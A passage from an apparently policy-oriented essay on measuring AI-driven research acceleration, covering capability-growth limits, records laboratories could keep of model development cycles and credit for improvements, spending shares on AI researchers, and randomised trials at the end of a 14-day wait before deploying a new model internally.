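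Other restrictions work without an estimate of R. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* mentions limits on how much capability may increase per month, and pauses when AI reaches certain levels of capability. A regulator could enforce either by measuring capability directly. The regulator would have to choose a scale, though, and a limit that is strict on one scale could be loose on another.

### What laboratories could record

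Companies could collect much of the missing evidence. The simplest record would list, for each model, when pretraining and post-training began and ended, when researchers first used the model, and when an improvement made with its help went into a successor. These dates would provide the measurements of cycle length that Ord and Burtsev both want, and would show how much of each cycle a 14-day wait takes up.

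A second record, equivalent to contact tracing, could link each accepted improvement to the models that helped to produce it, including unreleased ones, and note its measured effect. It could help to estimate the fraction of potential gains that reach successor systems and the transfer of improvements between organisations, both of which Burtsev asks for. Cunningham and colleagues ask what share of technical advances AI produces. Anyone using such records would still need to correct for growth and apply the rule for sharing credit described earlier.

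Cunningham and colleagues also want to know how research spending divides among staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. The last share could be especially informative, but they found no public data on it. If companies spend efficiently, the response of research to capability equals that share multiplied by γ, the exponent in the paper's formula for comparing models. With γ at 0.3, the share would have to be about half of all research spending to reach the paper's central threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. With γ at 0.15, even spending the whole research budget on running AI researchers would fall slightly short.

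Trials could show what would have happened without an AI model, but records alone can't. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, or using AI labour in place of people to make the trial cheaper. A cheaper substitute is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both. Cunningham and colleagues also call for a randomised trial to measure how much productivity rises with extra capability.

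The end of the 14-day wait is a convenient time to run a trial. A company could give the new model to half its teams, chosen at random, while the others keep using the old one for another two weeks. The difference in their progress would be direct evidence of what the new model adds. Code sharing between teams would blur the comparison, and two weeks is too short to see improvements that help only in the next training run. Repeating the trial with each new model would still show whether the contribution was growing.
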